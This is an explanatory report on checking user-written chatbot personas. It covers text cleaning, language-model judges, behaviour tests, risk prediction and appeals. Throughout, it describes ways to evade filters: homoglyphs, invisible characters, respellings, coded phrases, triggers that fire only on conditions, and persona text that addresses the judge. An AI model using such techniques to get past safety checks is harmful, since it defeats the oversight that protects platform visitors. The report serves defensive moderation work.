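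*DeBERTa-ConPara* provides some recent support for keeping the original text. Its developers first cleaned both the training text and the text to be checked, but later found that cleaning the training text removed useful examples of disguised writing. Their final version is trained on the original text and cleans only the text it checks.

These results and those of Creanga and Dinu come from detectors of AI-written text, so they don't show how much cleaning improves a guardrail. Some safety systems have no cleaning step. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which describes a system that screens prompts partly by comparing them with known attacks, lists as a limitation that the system doesn't handle homoglyphs. Substituted characters can make a prompt look too different from the known attacks for the system to detect it.

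A change made by cleaning is not a useful warning by itself. Suppose cleaning alters 5,000 of 100,000 new personas, mostly because of typing mistakes, accents and unusual names. In 60 of those 5,000, a gambling word appears only after cleaning, and reviewers find that 45 of the 60 promote a casino. If those 45 are the only violations among the 5,000, flagging only the 60 would be right 75% of the time, while flagging all 5,000 would be right about 1% of the time.

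The remaining 15 might include a few Wagners, so the service shouldn't reject all 60 automatically. The Unicode Consortium suggests treating unusual characters as one factor among several, or giving a "soft no" that the person can appeal with more information. A chatbot service could hold back the persona and show its author which word caused the problem.

Recording which cleanup step exposed the forbidden word would also help show whether the spelling was deliberate. A Cyrillic letter in an otherwise English "casino" is hard to type by accident, but "cassino" may be a misspelling or the name of an Italian town.

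### Checking the version that the model receives

Cleaning can create a new gap if the checker and the chatbot's model receive different text. Suppose a service deletes invisible characters before the check but sends the original persona to the model. If those characters contain an instruction that the model can interpret, the cleaning makes the check worse by hiding that instruction from the checker.

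A service can also miss blocked words if it checks the original text and applies NFKC afterwards. A blocklist may miss "casino" in full-width letters, which NFKC then converts to ordinary letters before the model receives the instruction.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version and testing whether the checker and the model handle unusual characters the same way.

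Sending the fully cleaned text to both the checker and the model would ensure that they receive the same text, but it would spoil many personas. A recipe's 1¼ cups would become 11⁄4 cups, and Wagner might become "wager". It is better to make only safe changes to the saved text, such as deleting an invisible character between two Latin letters. The checker then receives exactly the text that the model will receive, along with more heavily cleaned copies that are never sent to the model.

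This means checking a persona two or three times, but only when someone saves it or the checks change. Unicode updates are one reason to check again. NFKC gives the same result for existing characters in every new version, but the look-alike table can change. A service that stores skeletons of its blocklist words has to recompute them after each update, or words that used to match may stop matching.

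## Do language-model judges and test conversations catch what text filters miss?

Cleaning can turn "ch1ps" back into "chips", but a checker still has to work out what a persona means. A service can do this by giving a language-model judge the whole field and the written rules. It can also run a behaviour test, talking to the saved character and checking its replies, so the spelling in the field no longer matters. Some researchers have instead tried to use traits such as occupation and personality to predict which characters will misbehave.

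### Judges that work from a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that take a written policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this approach works especially well for new harms and for rules with fine distinctions. A chatbot service could write a rule that characters may gamble in a story but may not send visitors to a real casino, and start applying it the same day.

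In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 in thinking mode and 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner, the judge OpenAI uses internally. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the two open models had F1 scores of about 80 per cent. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The paper includes no results for classifying misspelled or coded text.

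Other developers have since built similar judges. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one that applies a supplied policy to text and images together. Checking both could help catch the respelled names that Graphika found, because the characters' portraits showed who the names referred to.

### Which rules judges get wrong

To study what makes written policies hard to apply, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, created 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot and wrote three policies for each. The simplest policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules in invented terminology. The judge had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, about six on average. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which it got the whole set right.

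| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

A service that only needs to know whether a persona breaks any rule has an easier task, but the smaller judge still needs help with a long policy. It did far better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions already attached, though this requires a separate request for each rule.

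Like a blocklist, GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and ignored that the chatbot had denied the statement or attributed it to someone else. A judge with this weakness might flag Captain Mara for warning her crew about casinos. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9 per cent of cases, and the researchers left those cases out of its scores. A service needs a rule for refusals, since treating them as approvals could let through some of the worst texts.

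### Judges on real posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Human reviewers found that 2.7 per cent of the posts broke Bluesky's rules. Each model in the table received the full policy.

| Checker | Violating posts caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
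| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% |

Fewer than 30 of the posts broke the rules, so these percentages are rough. Still, most of the judges caught several times as many violations as Bluesky's own system, though many of their flags were wrong. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained specifically for safety checks, did worse than the general-purpose Llama 4, so a product sold as a guardrail is not necessarily better at applying a platform's own rules.

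The wording of the policy also made a large difference. When the models had only short descriptions of each violation, they flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and made the verdicts more accurate. Giving the models past moderation decisions as examples worked about as well for the best models, but it made Gemma 4 take more than six times as long.

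With the full written policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute. Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49 for 4,000 posts, or about a cent each. Long persona fields would cost more to check.

OpenAI considers gpt-oss-safeguard too slow and expensive to run on everything, even though the larger version fits on a single H100 AI chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to select the content worth examining. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of total computing.

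### Asking the judge to restate the text

A language-model judge could write out a disguised persona in plain words before deciding whether it is safe. A similar instruction helped Qwen3-30B solve maths problems full of invisible characters, but it may not help as much with judging personas, which is a different task.

The closest test on moderation is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues asked all 12 models in their Chinese experiment to write down the text they saw, the message they thought the writer intended and a short interpretation, along with their verdict. The models were still 5 percentage points less accurate at classifying altered text than normal text. The researchers didn't report the same test without the restating step, so that step may have prevented some mistakes. The models' answers showed that some misread the characters, some failed to recover the message, and some recovered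 it but gave the wrong verdict.

Restoring disguised text can be difficult. Lee and colleagues asked four language models to restore disguised Korean sentences. All four did poorly without examples, and five examples helped only a little. GPT-4.1 did best, and the three open models improved most with further training. Small classifiers trained on disguised text came close to GPT-4.1 or beat it at detecting toxic sentences. A company that knows which disguises its users favour may therefore get more from training a small classifier than from paying for a large judge.

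A service should give the judge the original persona as well as the restated one, since a bad restoration can remove a violation or add one. Restating also does little for coded words, because a phrase like "warm rolls at the bakery" is already in plain English. Asking the judge whether any word seems to have a special meaning in the persona would probably help more. GPT-3 explained far more dog whistles when the question mentioned a secret meaning. But the judge may be unable to work out a private code that the persona never explains.

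Persona fields also consist largely of instructions, and a judge might follow them instead of assessing them. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with user messages that contradicted its main instructions, the larger model resisted 73 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51 per cent. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, so they may do better as judges. Even so, a service's own tests should include personas with text addressed to the judge.

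### Talking to 782 custom GPTs

A behaviour test avoids some of these problems because it examines what the chatbot does with the text. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, built an automatic version for the GPT Store. They could not see the GPTs' instructions, so their program worked only from public details and replies:

1. It searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and saved the title and description of each GPT it found.
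2. GPT-4o wrote questions for each GPT that invited it to break a particular rule. The rules covered romantic companionship, other people's privacy and academic cheating.
3. The program asked the questions through the ChatGPT website and recorded the replies.
4. GPT-4o judged each reply against the rule. OpenAI's rules are short, so the researchers had expanded them into detailed criteria.
5. If any reply broke the rule, the program counted the whole GPT as violating.

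Three of the researchers first labelled 30 replies independently to check whether people could agree on the verdicts. They agreed well on replies to direct requests, but hardly more than chance when the request came as role-play or a story. The researchers therefore used only direct questions, five for each GPT.

They then compared the judge with one person's labels on 40 replies. It matched 39 of the 40 labels (97.5 per cent), with an F1 score of 0.975. With so few replies, its true accuracy could be as low as 87 per cent. Errors also add up when one flagged reply is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of acceptable replies, and the errors were independent, a GPT that gave five acceptable replies would have a 12 per cent chance (1 − 0.975⁵) of failing.

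The program found 821 GPTs and finished testing 782, of which it judged 459 (58.7 per cent) to be in violation. The share was 98.0 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones. These figures are a poor guide to the whole store because the researchers had searched for words associated with violations. GPTRACKER, which counted only GPTs whose public text revealed misuse, put the share at about one in 370.

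The test cost $10.06, or just over a cent per GPT. That paid for GPT-4o to write the questions and judge the answers, but not for the GPTs' own replies, which a platform would also have to generate. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a person spending five minutes on one GPT would cost about $1.25 in wages.

The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each one through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs were gone.

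### When the base model is responsible

A bad reply does not prove that the saved instructions are bad. Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary GPT-4 and managed to complete the comparison for 688 GPTs.

| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The verdict was the same in 93 per cent of cases. Of the 382 custom GPTs that broke a rule, 348 had a base model that also broke it. One popular GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. Its builder probably did not ask for this, since ordinary GPT-4 tends to write essays too.

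In the other 34 cases, the instructions may have caused the difference. But language models can give different answers to the same question, and 14 cases changed in the opposite direction. A service should therefore ask each question several times, with and without the persona, before blaming the author.

The comparison with base models is less useful when the rule concerns a chatbot's purpose. OpenAI bans GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", and a GPT with a permanent girlfriend persona breaks that rule even if ordinary GPT-4 will also flirt on request. Several romantic GPTs also did things the base models didn't, such as linking to outside services that advertised similar chatbots.

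### Personas that misbehave only sometimes

A behaviour test can miss a violation if it doesn't include the right request. One cybersecurity GPT helped with monitoring software when the request described a legitimate use. It refused when the request mentioned that the person being monitored had not consented, then helped again when the request did not mention consent. A test that included only the second request would have passed the GPT.

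Suppose Captain Mara recommends the casino only when a visitor says he is bored, and one in ten test conversations includes a bored visitor. Five conversations would have a 41 per cent chance of revealing the recommendation (1 − 0.9⁵), and 29 would be needed to reach 95 per cent. If the trigger is a particular phrase, ordinary test questions might never reveal the problem.

A platform has an advantage over outside researchers because it can read the saved text. A judge could look for conditions such as "when the visitor is bored" and write test questions that meet them. It could also test a suspected code by asking Mara what people do at the bakery. If she describes roulette tables, the service learns what the code means without having known it in advance. If she talks about bread, the model may not have understood the code, although a visitor could still explain it later.

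Testing should also include longer conversations. Rodriguez and colleagues treat their result as a minimum partly because they judged only single replies. A persona might behave well at first and recommend the casino only in its tenth reply.

### Predicting trouble from a character's traits

Testing millions of characters in long conversations would be expensive, so a service might first predict which ones need it. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, developed such a predictor from tests on 16 popular platforms. On each platform they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 at random. They asked each character 50 questions from a set of 5,000, and a judge model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. On average, 65.1 per cent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose language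 models without a persona.

The persona fields may not have caused that gap, because the platforms often use models they have adapted for role-play. But the rate of unsafe answers differed between characters on the same platform by more than chance would explain. Characters who were cruel or disliked the user tended to give more unsafe answers, and humble or optimistic ones gave fewer.

To build the predictor, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's occupation, appearance, personality, relationship to the user and other traits. They added each character's popularity and whether it was allowed to produce adult content. They called a character "unsafer" if its share of unsafe answers was more than one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They trained six kinds of statistical model on 80 per cent of the characters and tested them on the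 rest.

The best model had an F1 score of 0.81. It was less reliable at predicting particular kinds of harm, with F1 scores of about 0.7 for seven of the 16 categories and below 0.67 for the other nine. The researchers left all characters between the two groups out of both training and testing. If the characters' scores followed a bell curve, that would be about a third of all characters, and probably the hardest to classify. A platform would have to classify those too, so it should expect worse results.

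The predictor does not use a list of forbidden words, so respelling a word may not affect it. However, it can easily be wrong about individual characters. It would rate a cheerful, humble captain who promotes a casino as safe and a cruel pirate who never mentions gambling as dangerous. Its predictions are a reasonable way to choose which characters to test first, but a poor reason to reject one. Wei and colleagues, who presented the study at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, suggest showing visitors specific warnings and giving character authors feedback while they write. Because fiction needs villains, they don't want platforms to remove every unsafe character.

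### Checking real replies

Reply checks can catch what test questions miss because real visitors will eventually say things no tester thought of. The service doesn't need to check every reply to find a persona that regularly misbehaves. Suppose a character has 373 interactions and recommends the casino in 37 of them. If the service checks a random 5 per cent of replies and recognises every recommendation, it has an 85 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁷) of catching at least one. It could then check all of that character's replies and re-examine the saved text.

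The method works much less well for a private persona with only a few conversations. It also finds the problem after some visitors have seen it, so for serious harms the service has to check each reply before showing it. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner similarly for images and video, checking the output step by step during generation so it can block unsafe results.

A flagged reply may be caused by the visitor or the base model rather than the character's instructions. If the reply check had a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, an acceptable character with 373 interactions would collect about two false flags. The service should compare a character's rate of flagged replies with that of other characters on the same model, rather than remove the character after its first flag.

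### Edits after approval

An author could have a harmless captain approved and add the casino later. To prevent this, the service can keep using the approved version until the edited one passes. The judge should receive the whole persona each time, including the fields that haven't changed. Otherwise an author could explain a code in one edit and add the instruction to use it in the next, and neither edit would look suspicious by itself.

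A service could run the text checks on every edit but repeat the test conversations only when the meaning changes or the author publishes the character, since a full behaviour test after every minor correction would be wasteful. It should also repeat them when it updates the chatbot's model, because the new model may decode a spelling or code that the old one didn't. Personas that use outside services need occasional retesting even if nobody edits them, because the outside content can change.

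### What a million personas would mean for honest users

Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 personas, of which 0.5 per cent break the rules, and it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 violating personas | 4,500 | 500 |
| 995,000 acceptable personas | 19,900 | 975,100 |

Only 18 per cent of the flags are right, and the rest fall on 19,900 authors who have done nothing wrong. Current judges might not do better. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of the acceptable Bluesky posts. If 0.5 per cent of posts had broken the rules, about one in five of its flags would have been right.

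A second check can make flags much more accurate. Suppose a slower judge examines the 24,400 flagged personas, confirms 90 per cent of the real violations and clears 90 per cent of the others. That would leave 4,050 correct flags and 1,990 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct, but another 450 violations would be missed. At a cent per persona, the second check would cost about $244, compared with $10,000 for running the slower judge on all one million personas. The benefit would be smaller if both checks misread the same texts, such as crime stories.

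### Limiting repeated attempts

Even a good check needs a limit on retries. If it has a 95 per cent chance of catching each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A limit of five attempts reduces that to 23 per cent, and a limit of three reduces it to 14 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. If a judge gave the same verdict on every version of a persona, the user's chance of success would stay at 5 per cent however often they tried. But a user who learns from each rejection might succeed more often than the calculation suggests.

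Repeated flags are also evidence that a user is breaking the rules, but that evidence can be weak. In the example with a million personas, only 18 per cent of those flagged by a single check are violations. If each flagged author edits the text and tries again, and the check flags 90 per cent of violating versions but only 2 per cent of acceptable ones, a second flag raises the probability of a violation to 91 per cent. But whatever confused the check the first time is probably still in the text, which makes it more likely to flag an acceptable version again. If it flags half of the acceptable second versions, the probability rises only to 29 per cent.

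The user's edits are better evidence of intent than the number of failures. Someone who respells "casino" instead of deleting the line about it probably isn't trying to comply. After a few failures, the service could make the user wait or have a person review the latest version. It should count attempts across the whole account, because a user could easily avoid a per-persona limit by creating a new persona.

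### Dialect, swearing and reclaimed words

False alarms may affect some groups of users more than others. Someone who writes a Scottish character's lines in dialect uses many spellings that a checker could mistake for attempts to disguise words. Majumdar and colleagues did not examine whether their judges were biased against some groups of authors. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard for social bias with a set of questions about people, and it did better than the models it was based on. However, those questions do not measure how often it wrongly flags dialect.

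The differences between languages are larger. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85 per cent in Spanish, 73 per cent in Swahili and 60 per cent in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that the test does not directly measure classification, but a judge that is weaker in Yoruba will probably make more mistakes with Yoruba personas.

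Some groups also use words among themselves that would be insults from anyone else. Twitch, a live-streaming site, allows this if the speaker clearly means the word to be empowering or affectionate. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the site's automatic filter, covers both these uses and altered spellings. A filter that catches more respelled insults will also catch more respelled terms of affection unless something else examines the context. Before changing a check, a service could measure how often the check wrongly flags acceptable personas in each dialect and language the service supports.

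### Complaints from GPT builders

In *Literally every new GPT or update I make false flagged*, on OpenAI's community forum, a builder complains that OpenAI wrongly blocked a science fiction character for "sexual content". The character, General R0Y6L8, is a military computer that advises people on paranormal threats. Its instructions contained nothing sexual apart from a common swear word, which the builder had used to describe some boring officials.

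The builder removed the swear word, but OpenAI still refused to publish the GPT, this time without mentioning sexual content. Other users said that editing never cleared a GPT once OpenAI had flagged it, and that appeals took far too long. One of them changed the offending phrase in a new copy, which OpenAI accepted. The builder then did the same, and it worked.

The users were describing their own experiences and could only guess at the cause. Some suspected the military language instead. If a flag does stay with the GPT whatever its text says, the system punishes people who correct a mistake in the original but doesn't stop people who start again with a copy. It would be fairer to check each corrected version afresh, while still counting it towards the limit on attempts.

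### Appeals and graded responses

An appeal helps only if someone reviews it promptly. In the example above, if a tenth of the 19,900 wrongly flagged authors appealed and each case took five minutes, reviewers would need about 166 hours. The other nine-tenths would get no help, so the service should also review a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed. It could use both sets of decisions as examples for improving the checks.

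Reviewers will not always agree either. When two of Majumdar's colleagues reviewed cases where two judges had disagreed, they often differed over which verdict was better. Written explanations would help, because an author who knows which rule and which sentence caused the problem can point out that the casino belongs to the villain or rewrite the line. These explanations would also help someone trying to evade the check, which is another reason to limit attempts.

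A service can reserve outright rejection for clear violations. The instructions in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) include a middle label, "Controversial", for messages that contain nothing explicitly forbidden but whose intent or context could be misread. A chatbot service could let the author of such a persona use it privately while the service runs test conversations, then publish it if they go well. This would suit a rule against advertising casinos, which mainly protects visitors, but not a rule against encouraging self-harm, because the person most at risk may be the author.
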